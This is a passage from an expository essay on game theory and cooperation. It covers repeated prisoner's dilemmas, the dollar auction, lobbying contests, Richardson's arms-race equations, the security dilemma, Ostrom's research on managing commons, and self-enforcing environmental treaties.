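People also had to learn to take the future into account. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the chance of another round from about 10% to 90% would increase cooperation in the opening round from 49% to 62% in a person's first game, and from 20% to 81% in their fifteenth.

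Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested more directly whether better reasoning helps. They grouped students by their scores on an intelligence test, without telling them, and had each group's members play one another. In the prisoner's dilemma with a 75% chance of another round, both kinds of group cooperated at similar rates at first. Cooperation then rose to 80–90% in the high-scoring groups but stayed at about 40% in the others. This was partly because people in the low-scoring groups more often defected just after both players had cooperated, for a gain of only 2 points on top of 48.

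When the chance of another round was only 50%, cooperation was low in both kinds of group, apart from one high-scoring session. In a repeated stag hunt, both kinds of group soon learned to cooperate. Intelligence therefore helped most where cooperation was possible but people had to resist a short-term gain to keep it going. However, *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, by Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, found that telling players each other's intelligence scores reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because high scorers trusted low scorers less.

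### What a known last round does

Suppose instead that both players know the game will last exactly eight rounds. In round eight there is no later round to influence, so both defect whatever has happened before. Both can foresee this in round seven, so they know that cooperating then would gain them nothing in round eight, and they defect in round seven too. The same reasoning applies to round six, and so on back to round one. Game theorists call this backward induction.

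In this game, looking further ahead makes both players worse off. Two players who follow the argument all the way get 8 points each, while two who think only about the last two rounds, and cooperate until then, get 20 each.

Real players don't usually defect from the start. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) had people play up to 30 games of either four or eight rounds, with a weak or a strong temptation to defect. In the eight-round game with the weak temptation, cooperation in the first round rose to nearly 90% as players gained experience. Cooperation in the last rounds fell, and the round in which it most often broke down came about one round earlier with every ten games.

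Most people learned to cooperate until a particular round and defect from then on. The best reply to somebody who will start defecting in round five is to start in round four, and the best reply to that is to start in round three. The players were gradually discovering backward induction, starting from the end of the game. Embrey and colleagues fitted a model of each person's learning and simulated 1,000 games. In the version most favourable to cooperation, first-round cooperation was still declining very slowly, and it could stay above 80% even after long experience. In the other three versions, it soon fell below 10%.

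Longer games seem to encourage cooperation mainly because players have more to gain from it. Another common explanation is that people can't reason back through so many rounds. Embrey and colleagues tested this by comparing a four-round game that had a weak temptation to defect with an eight-round game that had a strong one. They chose the payoffs so that players needed about the same confidence in each other to start cooperating. Players opened with cooperation at similar rates in both games, mostly between 40% and 60%, even though backward induction takes twice as many steps in the longer game.

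*Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982), by the economist David Kreps and three colleagues, explains how doubt about the other player can also make it rational to cooperate for most of a game with a known end. Suppose A thinks there is a small chance that B plays tit-for-tat, which means starting with cooperation and then copying the other player's last move. A then has a reason to cooperate early on, in case B does. Even if B is an ordinary planner, B has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, because defecting first would reveal the truth and A would then stop cooperating. Both therefore cooperate until near the end.

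Uncertainty about the length of the game can also make cooperation possible. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough. Common knowledge means that both players know the number, know that the other knows it, and so on without end. Backward induction is valid, but it requires a degree of shared certainty that people outside a laboratory rarely have.

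### A forecast that everyone cannot share

In the fish war and the repeated dilemma, a planner can work out what the others will do. In other situations, no forecast can be right if everybody believes it. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, based his example on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that had Irish music on Thursdays. A hundred people decide separately each week whether to go. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up, so each person goes if they expect fewer than 60 and otherwise stays at home. They know only how many went in earlier weeks.

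If all 100 people share a forecast, it proves wrong, like Merton's self-defeating prediction, because they all go to the bar when they expect it to be quiet and all stay home when they expect a crowd. A better forecasting method would fail in the same way if everyone adopted it. No one can deduce the right method either, because many are reasonable and the correct choice depends on what the other 99 people are using.

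Arthur simulated people who reason less ambitiously. He gave each of them a random selection of simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week", "the average of the last four weeks" or "the same as five weeks ago". Every week, each person followed whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far, then checked all their rules against the actual attendance.

Average attendance always settled at 60. At any time, about 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people and 60% predicted fewer, but people kept switching between rules. Arthur reasoned that if 70% of the rules in use predicted a crowd for a long time, only 30 people would go, so rules that predicted about 30 would be accurate. More people would then use those rules, and attendance would rise again. The same process removed any regular cycle. If several people expected a crowd because there had been one three weeks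 earlier, they stayed away, which broke the pattern.

Average attendance came close to the bar's capacity of 60 more because the forecasts disagreed than because any one of them was good. If every forecasting rule predicted fewer than 60 people, everyone would go every week and never learn. Arthur did not prove that attendance must settle at 60. He expected that more intelligent forecasters would not change the result much, but he did not test this.

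An average attendance of 60 also does not mean that people usually enjoy the bar. If each person independently had a 60% chance of going each week, attendance would average 60, but on about 54% of nights 60 or more people would turn up and nobody would enjoy it. A rota that sent 59 people each week would avoid this, but everyone would have to agree on it.

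## Why do rivals escalate further than any of them wanted?

Two hundred students apply to a school that has a hundred places and admits those with the highest exam marks. One student hires a tutor and moves up the list, which moves somebody else down. The others respond by hiring tutors too. Everyone's marks rise, but the school still admits a hundred students, mostly the ones it would have admitted anyway, and all two hundred families have paid for lessons.

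The students are competing for rank, so each one's gain cancels somebody else's. A herder on Hardin's pasture harms the others only as a side effect of keeping more animals, whereas people competing for rank are trying to get ahead of each other. How much effort each of them needs to make therefore depends on how much the others make.

### The dollar auction

Shubik (1971), in *The Dollar Auction game*, described a party game in which such a contest escalates further than the players wanted. An auctioneer offers a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay his bid and gets nothing.

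Suppose bids in a dollar auction rise in steps of 5 cents, and A has bid 20 cents and B 25. A can stop and lose 20 cents, or bid 30 cents and hope to gain 70. If he bids, B faces the same kind of choice. Once one of them has bid 50 cents and the other 55, they are certain to pay more than a dollar between them. The bids keep rising until B offers a dollar against A's 95 cents. Stopping would now cost A 95 cents, while winning with a bid of $1.05 would cost him only 5. If he bids, B can stop and lose a dollar, or bid $1.10 and hope to lose only 10 cents. As Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) explains, the bidders go past a dollar for the same reason they bid up to it.

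A can reasonably go on, because he has to pay his earlier bid whatever he does. Taking the lead costs him another 10 cents, and he gets a dollar if B then stops. If B doesn't stop, A can still quit, 10 cents worse off than before. The raise is therefore worth making if there is more than a 10% chance that B will stop, whether the bidding has reached 20 cents or $20.

Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, show that two bidders can be in equilibrium when whoever is behind raises with probability

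1 − 2δ/v

where δ is the step between bids and v is the value of the prize. Here that is 0.9. Each bidder then has exactly a 10% chance of winning with the next raise, so going on is no worse than stopping. Neither is making a mistake, yet the price passes a dollar in about 14% of the auctions that get as far as a second bid. But Ødegaard and Zheng also prove that in no equilibrium do the bidders pay more than a dollar between them on average, contrary to what Shubik had conjectured.

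Shubik reported that total payments of $3 to $5 were not uncommon at parties. In the equilibrium with a 10% chance of stopping, payments would reach $3 only about one time in twenty, so his guests probably went further than this reasoning can justify. (He recommended playing when spirits were high.)

The auction also has equilibria that are cheap for the bidders. Somebody bids 5 cents, and nobody else bids because a bidding war wouldn't be worth it. In the endless two-person version, according to *Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting* (2012), bidders who don't randomise are in equilibrium only if one always continues and the other always stops. But the rules don't determine which one should stop, and if each expects the other to, both keep bidding. Ødegaard and Zheng suggest that much of the observed escalation may be a coordination failure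 of this kind, which needs no psychological explanation.

Psychology also seems to help explain how laboratory bidders behave. In *The Dollar Auction Game* (Morone, Nuzzo and Caferra, 2016), eight pairs of opponents bid for a prize of 10 tokens, ten times in a row. The winner bid more than 10 in 26 of the 80 auctions, more than twice the share expected in the randomising equilibrium. In 40 of the 80, the two bids added up to more than the prize. One pair reached 60 and 59 in their second auction. They stopped at 0.3 and 0.2 in the fifth, but went back up to 12 and 11 in the eighth.

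Two-person teams did somewhat better, with the winner overbidding in 18 of 80 auctions. Several participants said afterwards that they had kept bidding to reduce their losses. Morone and colleagues also describe how J. Keith Murnighan sold a $20 bill for $54 in a class of seventy people, and a more extreme case in which the winner paid $2,000.

A known limit on what everyone can spend would prevent the escalation. Ødegaard and Zheng report that Barry O'Neill and others showed this by backward induction. The same reasoning destroys cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, but here it helps the players, because a bidder who can work out that the other would win at the limit has no reason to start bidding.

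### Spending on a fixed prize

In the dollar auction, each bid is an answer to the last one. In a simpler model that the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980, each rival decides once how much to spend. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, sets it out as a kind of lottery, in which a rival's chance of winning is that rival's share of everybody's spending. If the prize is worth V, a rival who spends e while the others spend R in total can expect to gain

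V × e/(e + R) − e

If two firms lobbying for a licence worth $8 million each spend $1 million, each has a 50% chance of winning and expects to gain $3 million. But if one firm raises its spending to $2 million, its chance rises to two-thirds and its expected gain to $3.33 million, while the other firm's expected gain falls to $1.67 million. In equilibrium, both spend $2 million. Each again has a 50% chance, but now expects to gain only $2 million, because together they have spent half the licence's value on lobbying. If they had tossed a coin for it instead, each would have expected to gain $4 million.

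For any number of rivals, an extra dollar of spending adds VR/(e + R)² to a rival's expected winnings, and the best reply is to spend until this equals one dollar. If n equal rivals all spend e, then R = (n − 1)e, which gives

e = V(n − 1)/n²

| Number of rivals | Each spends (% of prize) | All spend together (% of prize) | Each expects to gain (% of prize) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
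| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Each rival spends less as the field grows, but together they spend more, until almost the whole prize is gone.

These figures are for rivals who are equally strong, value the prize equally, don't mind risk and can't get their money back. They also depend on the chance of winning being exactly proportional to spending, and on the spending being of no use to anyone else.

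*Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) gives a more general formula, in which a rival's chance of winning is proportional to eʳ, where e is its spending and r measures how sensitive the result is to spending. Two equal rivals together spend r/2 of the prize's value. They waste a quarter of it if the official who awards the licence is hard to sway (r = 0.5), and all of it if the official is easily swayed (r = 2). Unequal rivals waste less, because the weaker one cuts back, which lets the stronger one cut back too. When r = 1, two firms that each value the licence at $6 million spend $3 million in total, but if it is worth $8 million to one and $4 million to the other, they spend $2.67 million.

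People in experiments spend more than the equilibrium amount. In the first laboratory test, in 1989, Edward Millner and Michael Pratt had pairs of people compete for an $8 prize, and average spending was well above the predicted $2. Across the 30 such experiments in Sheremeta's 2013 survey, the median excess was 72%. The excess grows with the number of rivals. In one experiment it was 30% with two people and 230% with nine, so the nine together spent almost three times the prize's value.

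Sheremeta's survey points to plain mistakes and the pleasure of winning as causes of overspending. In one of the experiments, more than 40% of participants paid to compete for a prize of zero. Bad forecasts of the rival's spending can't explain the overspending. In the $8 contest, the best reply to a rival who spends $2 is to spend $2, and the best reply to any other amount is less than $2, so a player who misjudges the rival but reasons correctly should spend too little.

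### Richardson's arms race

In an arms race there may be no single prize and no end. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, began writing equations for the causes of war while he was there. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives them for two countries, A and B, with arms x and y:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

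dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is the rate at which a country's arms are growing. In the first equation, ky is A's reaction to B's arms. The term ax, which Richardson called fatigue, is how much the burden of A's own arms slows that growth. The constant g is A's grievance, which makes A arm regardless of how many arms B has. The second equation has the same terms for B.

The two countries settle at a stable level of arms if

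ab > kl

so fatigue must outweigh reaction. Take a = b = 2 and g = h = 10. If neither country reacts to the other, each settles at 5 units of arms. If k and l are both 1, each settles at 10, although neither is any safer relative to the other than it was at 5. At 1.8 they settle at 50. At 2.1 there is no stable level, and both arsenals grow faster and faster.

A third country can make a stable pair unstable. With k and l at 1.2, two countries settle at 12.5 units each. If a third identical country joins them, each reacts to two rivals, and the total reaction of 2.4 exceeds the fatigue of 2. All three then arm without limit, even though any two of them alone would be stable.

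Richardson said that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The countries in his model react to each other automatically, as boids do. But governments that plan ahead can produce the same curves. Smith notes that the economist Michael Intriligator derived similar equations from the best strategies for fighting a nuclear war, so a good fit to the data would not show that governments were acting without thinking.

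Richardson's model usually fits actual military spending poorly. He saw support for it in the exponential growth of military spending by the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, but arms industries lobbying their own governments could have produced the same growth, as could two countries each responding to a third. Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an arms race between Greece and Turkey?*, report that attempts to estimate such models have generally failed. They found a long-run link between Greek and Turkish military spending, but not the kind that Richardson's equations imply. The model fitted Indian and Pakistani spending better from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both countries became nuclear powers.

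Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, argue that theory gives no reason to expect the strength of rivals' reactions to stay constant over time. This seems the most likely reason for the poor results, since planners revise their policies when governments, alliances or weapons change. Some governments have nonetheless adopted explicit rules for reacting to rivals. Before the First World War, Britain's policy was to have a navy as large as the next two combined.

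### When defence looks like attack

Richardson's k measures only how strongly a country reacts to its neighbour's arms. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz explained why even a country that just wants to be left alone would react, and named the problem the security dilemma. A state that arms for its own protection makes its neighbours less safe, because they can't be sure what it will do with the weapons. They arm in turn, and the first state ends up no safer than before.

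Robert Jervis argued in his 1978 article "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" that unwanted escalation between rivals depends on whether defence is easier than attack and whether others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

Two states may each want just enough arms to hold off the other. If defence is easy, each may need only half a unit of arms to stop one of the other's. When A has 10 units, B needs 5, and A could hold those off with 2.5, so A has no reason to add more. If attack is easier, stopping one unit may take 1.5. B then needs 15 units against A's 10, A needs 22.5 in response, B needs 33.75, and so on without end.

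The second sequence assumes that B could use its 15 units to attack. If they were forts, which can't cross a border, A would not need to respond, and the race would stop after one step. When everyone can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, a peaceful state can also show that it is peaceful by relying on forts, which would not be enough for a state that planned to conquer its neighbour.

Many weapons are hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Tanks can repel an invasion or lead one. Even a missile shield, which looks purely defensive, could let a country strike first and survive the retaliation. This is partly why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such systems in 1972. Beliefs about whether attack or defense has the advantage also matter. In 1914 most European general staffs thought attack had the advantage and planned to move first, but in the trench warfare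 that soon followed, defenders had it.

The dilemma is a stag hunt if each state would rather disarm together than be the only one armed, and a prisoner's dilemma if each prefers the reverse. Reassurance would not help in a prisoner's dilemma, because each state would still prefer to arm even if it were sure the other would disarm.

### When the aims really conflict

Some rivals arm because they want incompatible things. A government that intends to take a province from its neighbour needs more arms than the neighbour has. The neighbour may regret the cost of its own weapons, but it is right to be afraid.

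Historians disagree about which of these descriptions fits the years before 1914. Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary when the war began, wrote after it ended that "Great armaments lead inevitably to war", a view that Richardson cited. In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Christopher Clark spreads the responsibility among several governments, whose leaders he calls "watchful but unseeing". But the German historian Fritz Fischer argued in 1961 that Germany's leaders sought world power and knowingly risked a general war in July 1914 to get it.

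The naval race is evidence for both sides. Germany's navy law of 1900 called for a fleet so strong that even the greatest sea power, which could only mean Britain, would endanger its own position by fighting it. Britain built faster, and in 1912 the British minister Richard Haldane went to Berlin to discuss slowing down. Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war in return for limits on the German fleet, and the talks failed. On Fischer's view, Germany's demand looks like an attempt to get a free hand on the continent, but it could also have been a precaution by a country that feared having to fight France and Russia at once.

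If Fischer is right, one of the governments preferred risking war to giving up its aims, so the war was not unintended in the way the traffic jam is, though nobody was aiming at four years of trench warfare.

Restraint and reassurance can end a security dilemma, but they give an aggressor an opening. A government that faces an arming rival has to choose a policy before it can be sure which situation it is in. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* recounts that the peacemakers of 1919 agreed with Grey and made disarmament an aim of the League of Nations. The 1930s then seemed to refute him, because the problem was that France, Britain and the United States failed to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan.

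### Rivalry that benefits others

Escalation can also benefit people who aren't taking part. Two competing bakers each make loaves at a cost of $2. A hundred customers a day would pay up to $4 for a loaf, and another 40 would pay up to $3. If both bakers charge $4, they split the hundred customers and make $100 each. But a baker who charges $3.90 gets all hundred and makes $190. The other then charges $3.80, and they keep undercutting each other until the price is close to $2. Neither baker then makes much, but all 140 customers can buy a loaf for less than they were willing to pay.

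Neither baker wanted that price. The hundred customers save almost $2 each, and the bakers together lose the same total amount. The other 40 can now buy bread, and each gets a loaf for about $1 less than it is worth to them. The street as a whole is therefore about $40 a day better off than when a loaf cost $4.

The bakers face much the same dilemma as the robbers, with the customers in the prosecutor's position. An agreement between the bakers would help them at the customers' expense, which is why most countries ban price-fixing. But they may not even need to talk. If they set prices every day rather than just once, the fear of a price war can keep both at $4, just as the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

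Spending in a contest can also benefit outsiders. Ødegaard and Zheng compare the dollar auction with the Netflix Prize, which in 2006 offered a million dollars for a film-recommendation program at least 10% better than the company's own. Netflix benefited from the work of all the contenders but had to pay only the winner. Sheremeta observes in a 2013 survey that a planner who cares about everybody's welfare wants less spending when firms lobby for favours, but may want more when they race for a patent.

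In the contest for the $8 million prize, two firms spend $4 million between them. If they spend it on lobbying, that money is lost. If they spend it on research and each dollar brings other people $1.50 in benefits, the public gains benefits worth $6 million, though the firms would still have preferred to spend less. The public gains less if both firms discover the same thing, because the second discovery adds little to the first.

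Whether a rivalry does more good than harm therefore depends on who bears the harm and whether the rivalry rewards effort that other people value. The students' tutoring is a waste if it consists of exam tricks, but not if it teaches them mathematics they will use. A baker can lower his price by buying a better oven, which helps everybody, or by dumping his ash in the river, which harms people downstream. He can also mix chalk into the flour. Customers can easily compare prices but can't see what is in the dough, so competition may reward adding chalk as much as buying a better oven. Companies that say they compete on the safety of their AI models face the same problem unless their customers can tell which model is safer.

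## What can planners do about it that a flock cannot?

The two neighbours with the narrow bridge can solve their problem with a phone call. If A promises to leave at 7:30, B does best to leave at 8:00, and A then does best to keep the promise. Next week they can swap. Planners who see a bad pattern coming can also bind themselves, change the payoffs, monitor one another or set up an authority that decides for all of them. Which of these they need depends on what causes the pattern.

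### When is talk enough?

Planners who lack confidence in each other can fix that by talking. In the stag hunt, a promise that raises a hunter's confidence in the other from 55% to 90% makes hunting the stag the better choice. The hunter who made the promise has no reason to lie, because his payoff from hunting hares is 3 whatever the other does.

If hares were scarce, however, a hunter who planned to chase them would gain by sending his rival after the stag, so he would promise to hunt stag whatever he intended. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that such a promise carries no information.

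The two robbers need a penalty for confessing, because promises won't keep them silent. Confessing gains a robber at most 2, so if their gang makes informers worse off by 3, silence is each robber's best choice whatever the other does. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the prospect of enough future rounds can also keep the players silent.

### Talk and fines in the laboratory

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that covenants without the sword are only words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner tested this claim in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), using agreements alone, fines alone, and both together. *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) describes the design and results.

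Eight people each received 10 or 25 tokens per round and could put them in a safe investment with a fixed return or in a shared fund that worked like the herders' pasture. In suitable units, each token in the fund earned 72 minus the total number of tokens there, on top of what it would have earned in the safe investment. The group did best with 36 tokens in the fund, which earned 36 each, or 1,296 in total. In equilibrium, each person put 8 tokens in the fund. Those 64 tokens earned 8 each, or 512 in total, which is 39% of the maximum.

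People with more tokens had a stronger temptation to cheat. If everyone else kept to an equal share of the 36, a person with 10 tokens could earn 305 by investing all of them, instead of 162. A person with 25 could earn 410 by investing 20. The table shows how well groups did when each member had 25 tokens, as a percentage of the maximum.

| | Before fees and fines | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
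| No talk, no fines | 21 | 21 |
| One discussion | 55 | 55 |
| A discussion before every round | 73 | 73 |
| Fines, no talk | 37 | 9 |
| One discussion, imposed fines | 85 | 67 |
| A discussion, then a vote for fines | 93 | 90 |

Although nobody enforced the groups' agreements and each person invested in private, a single discussion more than doubled the yield. When each person had 10 tokens, repeated discussion raised it from 34% to 99%.

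When players could not talk, they could still pay a fee to fine somebody they knew only by a computer number. They fined one another so much that the group ended up with less than if there had been no fines. A purely selfish player would never pay to fine anyone in the last round and, by backward induction, would never do it at all. Most fines hit people who had invested heavily, though some looked like revenge.

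People gained more from talking than the knowledge of which total was best. When another experimenter, Robert Moir, simply announced the best strategy, behaviour changed for one round and then reverted. In discussions, people also agreed on shares, came to trust one another when the totals matched the agreement, and scolded the unknown cheat when they did not.

The 90% in the last row probably overstates how well fines work, because it comes from groups that voted for them and may have been more cooperative to begin with. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, a later experiment, found that talk increased cooperation but fines did not, whether or not people could also talk. The case for letting people talk is therefore stronger than the case for letting them punish one another.

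### Commons that lasted

Hardin offered two ways to save a commons, which *Revisiting the Commons* quotes as "either socialism or the privatism of free enterprise". The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied that herders can meet, make rules and change them, unlike prisoners in separate cells.

In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) describes how her team screened more than 500 case studies for comparable information on the users, their rules and the state of the resource. They found that 18 of 25 farmer-run irrigation systems performed well, and that 33 of 44 groups of coastal fishers had informal rules about who could fish where and how. In Nepal, a comparison that eventually covered 229 irrigation systems found that farmer-run systems tended to grow more rice, share water more evenly and stay in better repair than government-run ones.

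No particular rule explained success. The team found 27 different rules about who could use a resource and 112 about how much they could take, where and when. Ostrom therefore looked for more general features that long-lived systems shared and failed ones lacked. Her eight design principles, in their revised form, are roughly these:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more also contribute more.
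3. Most users can take part in changing the rules.
4. Users, or people who answer to them, monitor both the resource and what everyone takes.
5. Penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government recognises their right to make rules.
8. If the resource is part of a larger system, there are several layers of governance, from local to regional or national.

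*Community Management of the Commons* describes a mountain village where, once a year, the village forester marks the trees to fell. Families form teams, share the work equally, and draw lots for the stacks of logs. Anyone who fells a tree at another time of year is easy to spot.

The graduated penalties in the fifth principle are much milder than the permanent retaliation that game theorists often use to explain cooperation. Ostrom's team found no community that relied on permanent retaliation.

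Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked the principles against 91 later studies. On a scale from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), the studies averaged 3.73. Among the individual cases with enough information, at least twice as many supported each principle as contradicted it. Most of the criticism came from theoretical papers, which averaged 2.33.

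These are correlations, and some of the influence may run the other way, since a village with a healthy forest has more reason to pay for guards. Randomised trials avoid this problem. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County, describes a set of trials covering 747 communities in six countries. Researchers introduced monitoring in 400 of them, chosen at random. Monitors in Brazil measured the water level in wells, and those in Peru received deforestation alerts by phone. On average, communities with monitoring used somewhat less of the resource and were somewhat more satisfied, but the trials tested only one of the eight principles, in communities that had not asked for it.

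### When a remedy backfires

A remedy can create a new problem by succeeding. *Lack of Cross-Scale Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management* (Cudney-Bueno and Basurto, 2009) describes fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California who set up their own marine reserves in 2002. The fishers kept to their rules, and stocks rose quickly. News of the recovery spread along the coast and attracted poachers, whom the fishers had no legal power to keep out. The local fishers then had little reason to limit their own fishing, and their compliance collapsed. They had expected stocks to recover, but presumably had not foreseen that the recovery would destroy the agreement that produced it. The agreement might have survived if the government had recognized their right to exclude outsiders, as in Ostrom's seventh principle.

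Authorities can also do harm by making rules they rarely enforce. Ostrom describes an experiment in Colombia in which villagers decided how much to take from a forest. The experimenters let five villages discuss the decision and limited everyone in five others to the amount that was best for the group, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round. The villages with the limit took more than those that talked. At those odds, a purely selfish person obeys only if the fine is more than sixteen times the gain from cheating. The villagers may also have felt less responsible for the forest once someone else took charge of it.

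### Agreements against outsiders

A village that keeps strangers off its pasture saves the grass partly by making the strangers go without. This may be fair if the villagers look after the land, but Ostrom's principles describe what makes an arrangement last, not whether it is fair.

The two bakers could use several of the same principles to keep the price of a loaf at $4. They would need to know who was in the agreement, check each other's prices and punish a price cut mildly at first. Most countries ban such agreements, deliberately leaving the bakers in their dilemma.

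### Who pays for enforcement?

If somebody in the ten-person game with the common pot gives nothing, a fine might make him contribute his 10 units in the next round. Each of the other nine would then gain 2. But if imposing the fine costs 3, whoever pays for it loses 1 overall, while the other eight still gain 2 each. So each of the nine wants someone else to impose the fine.

Enforcement is itself a public good, so people can free-ride on it, which game theorists call second-order free riding. If the fine makes the culprit contribute for two rounds, whoever paid to impose it gains 1 overall, but would still gain more by letting someone else impose it.

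Ostrom reports that in models of irrigation, farmers keep water theft in check only if catching thieves brings a large enough reward. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she describes Japanese villages that arranged such rewards by letting guards demand cash and sake from people they caught.

Other groups never appoint guards. In *Learning from regulatory failure*, groups of students shared a resource in a simulated foraging task. Nearly all the groups agreed on how to conserve it, but only about a third set up a way to enforce the agreement, and those groups cooperated better. But people sometimes overcome the problem without help. In one version of Ostrom's experiment, a group could talk only if enough of its members paid for it. Each member could have left the payment to the others, yet these groups earned about 80% of the maximum, compared with 34% for groups that could not talk.

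### Changing the payoffs

An authority that can tax everyone avoids this difficulty because it can pay its inspectors from the revenue. It can also deal with crowds too large to negotiate.

On Pigou's two roads, everyone crowded onto the one that slows down with traffic. It would be best if half of them took the other road, which always takes an hour. If the authority charges a toll on the crowded road that drivers consider as bad as 30 minutes of travel, half of them will switch. The rest will drive for only 30 minutes and pay the toll, which together are as bad as an hour's drive, so nobody gains by changing roads.

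The drivers are no better off yet, since each still spends the equivalent of an hour. The authority holds the gain as money. If it shares that money equally among all the drivers, each is better off by the equivalent of 15 minutes.

A toll works without trust or goodwill, so it suits a prisoner's dilemma with thousands of players. But the authority needs to know roughly how much delay each driver causes. The 8-point toll on the neighbours' bridge only moved their jam to half past seven.

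### Pledges that bind only if others pledge

People can sometimes make a binding agreement without an authority that plans for them, provided a court will enforce it. Suppose the ten people with the common pot sign an assurance contract in which each promises, "I will put in my 10 units if all ten of us sign, and otherwise I owe nothing."

Signing is now safe, because everybody keeps their 10 if anyone else refuses. If the other nine sign, a person who signs ends with 20 and a person who refuses ends with 10. The contract removes the risk of contributing alone and the chance to free-ride, so it solves both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter use a form of it, charging backers only if a project reaches its target.

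The contract's weakness is that a single refusal stops it from taking effect. If each person is 90% likely to sign, perhaps because some forget or distrust the organiser, all ten sign only 35% of the time. If eight signatures were enough, the contract would take effect 93% of the time.

But the lower threshold brings free riding back. Suppose somebody expects each of the other nine to sign with a probability of 90%. There is a 17% chance that exactly seven of them sign, and then signing raises this person's payoff from 10 to 16. There is a 77% chance that at least eight sign, and then signing lowers it by 8, because the threshold is met anyway. Refusing is clearly better, and if everybody reasons this way, nobody signs and the 90% estimate is wrong.

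In one equilibrium with a threshold of eight, exactly eight people sign and get 16 each, while the other two get 26 each. No signer can gain by backing out, because that would cancel the contract, but everyone would rather be one of the two who don't sign.

The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed in 1998 that if the contract fails, the organiser should pay a small bonus to everyone who signed. With a threshold of ten, signing is then strictly better than not signing, whatever the others do. The organiser can charge a fee when the contract succeeds, and should seldom have to pay the bonus.

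### Treaties without a court

No court can make a government sign a treaty, and few can make it keep one. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving or breaking it. The economist Scott Barrett concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that such treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource. His later paper, *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), shows why with a simple example.

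Five countries can each cut pollution. Each cut takes 4 from the country that makes it and gives 3 to every country, including that one.

| Number that cut | Each that cuts gets | Each that doesn't gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 11 | – |

The countries that sign the treaty decide together whether to cut, and Barrett assumes that they always do what they decide. A lone member would not cut, but two members would, since each gets a payoff of 2 instead of 0. If one of them left, the other would stop cutting, and the leaver's payoff would fall from 2 to 0. A third country has no reason to join, because its payoff would fall from 6 to 5. So two countries sign and three stay out and free-ride, although each of the five would get 11 if they all cut.

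A treaty of all five countries would fall apart because the members could not credibly threaten to abandon it if one left. The remaining four would carry on because they would still get 8 each by doing so, and the country that left would get 12 instead of 11.

In general, the treaty attracts the smallest number of members for whom cutting is worthwhile, which is the first whole number above

c/d

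where c is the cost of a cut and d is its benefit to each member. With 150 countries and the same cost and benefit, each could gain 446 if all of them cut, but still only two would sign. If a cut instead costs 149 and brings each country a benefit of 1, all 150 sign, because the treaty is worthless with even one fewer. Each country then gains just 1. Treaties of this sort tend to be either small or shallow, and they do least when there is most to gain.

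This helps explain why states mostly comply with treaties. Some scholars take that compliance as evidence that enforcement is unnecessary. Others reply that states mostly sign treaties that require little of them, and Barrett's results support this view.

Small treaties can work well. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* gives the example of the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, which had only four members. Large ones have slightly better prospects if they don't require members to do everything that would be best for the group. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) found that a treaty that requires less of its members can start small and grow large, but that broad, shallow agreements don't last as long as narrow, deep ones.

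Barrett's countries are all alike and can't pay one another or restrict trade. Real countries can.

### Why ozone was easier than climate

In 1987, 24 countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, every member of the United Nations later ratified it, developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995, and the rest of the world followed by 2010. A UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022 projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over the Antarctic.

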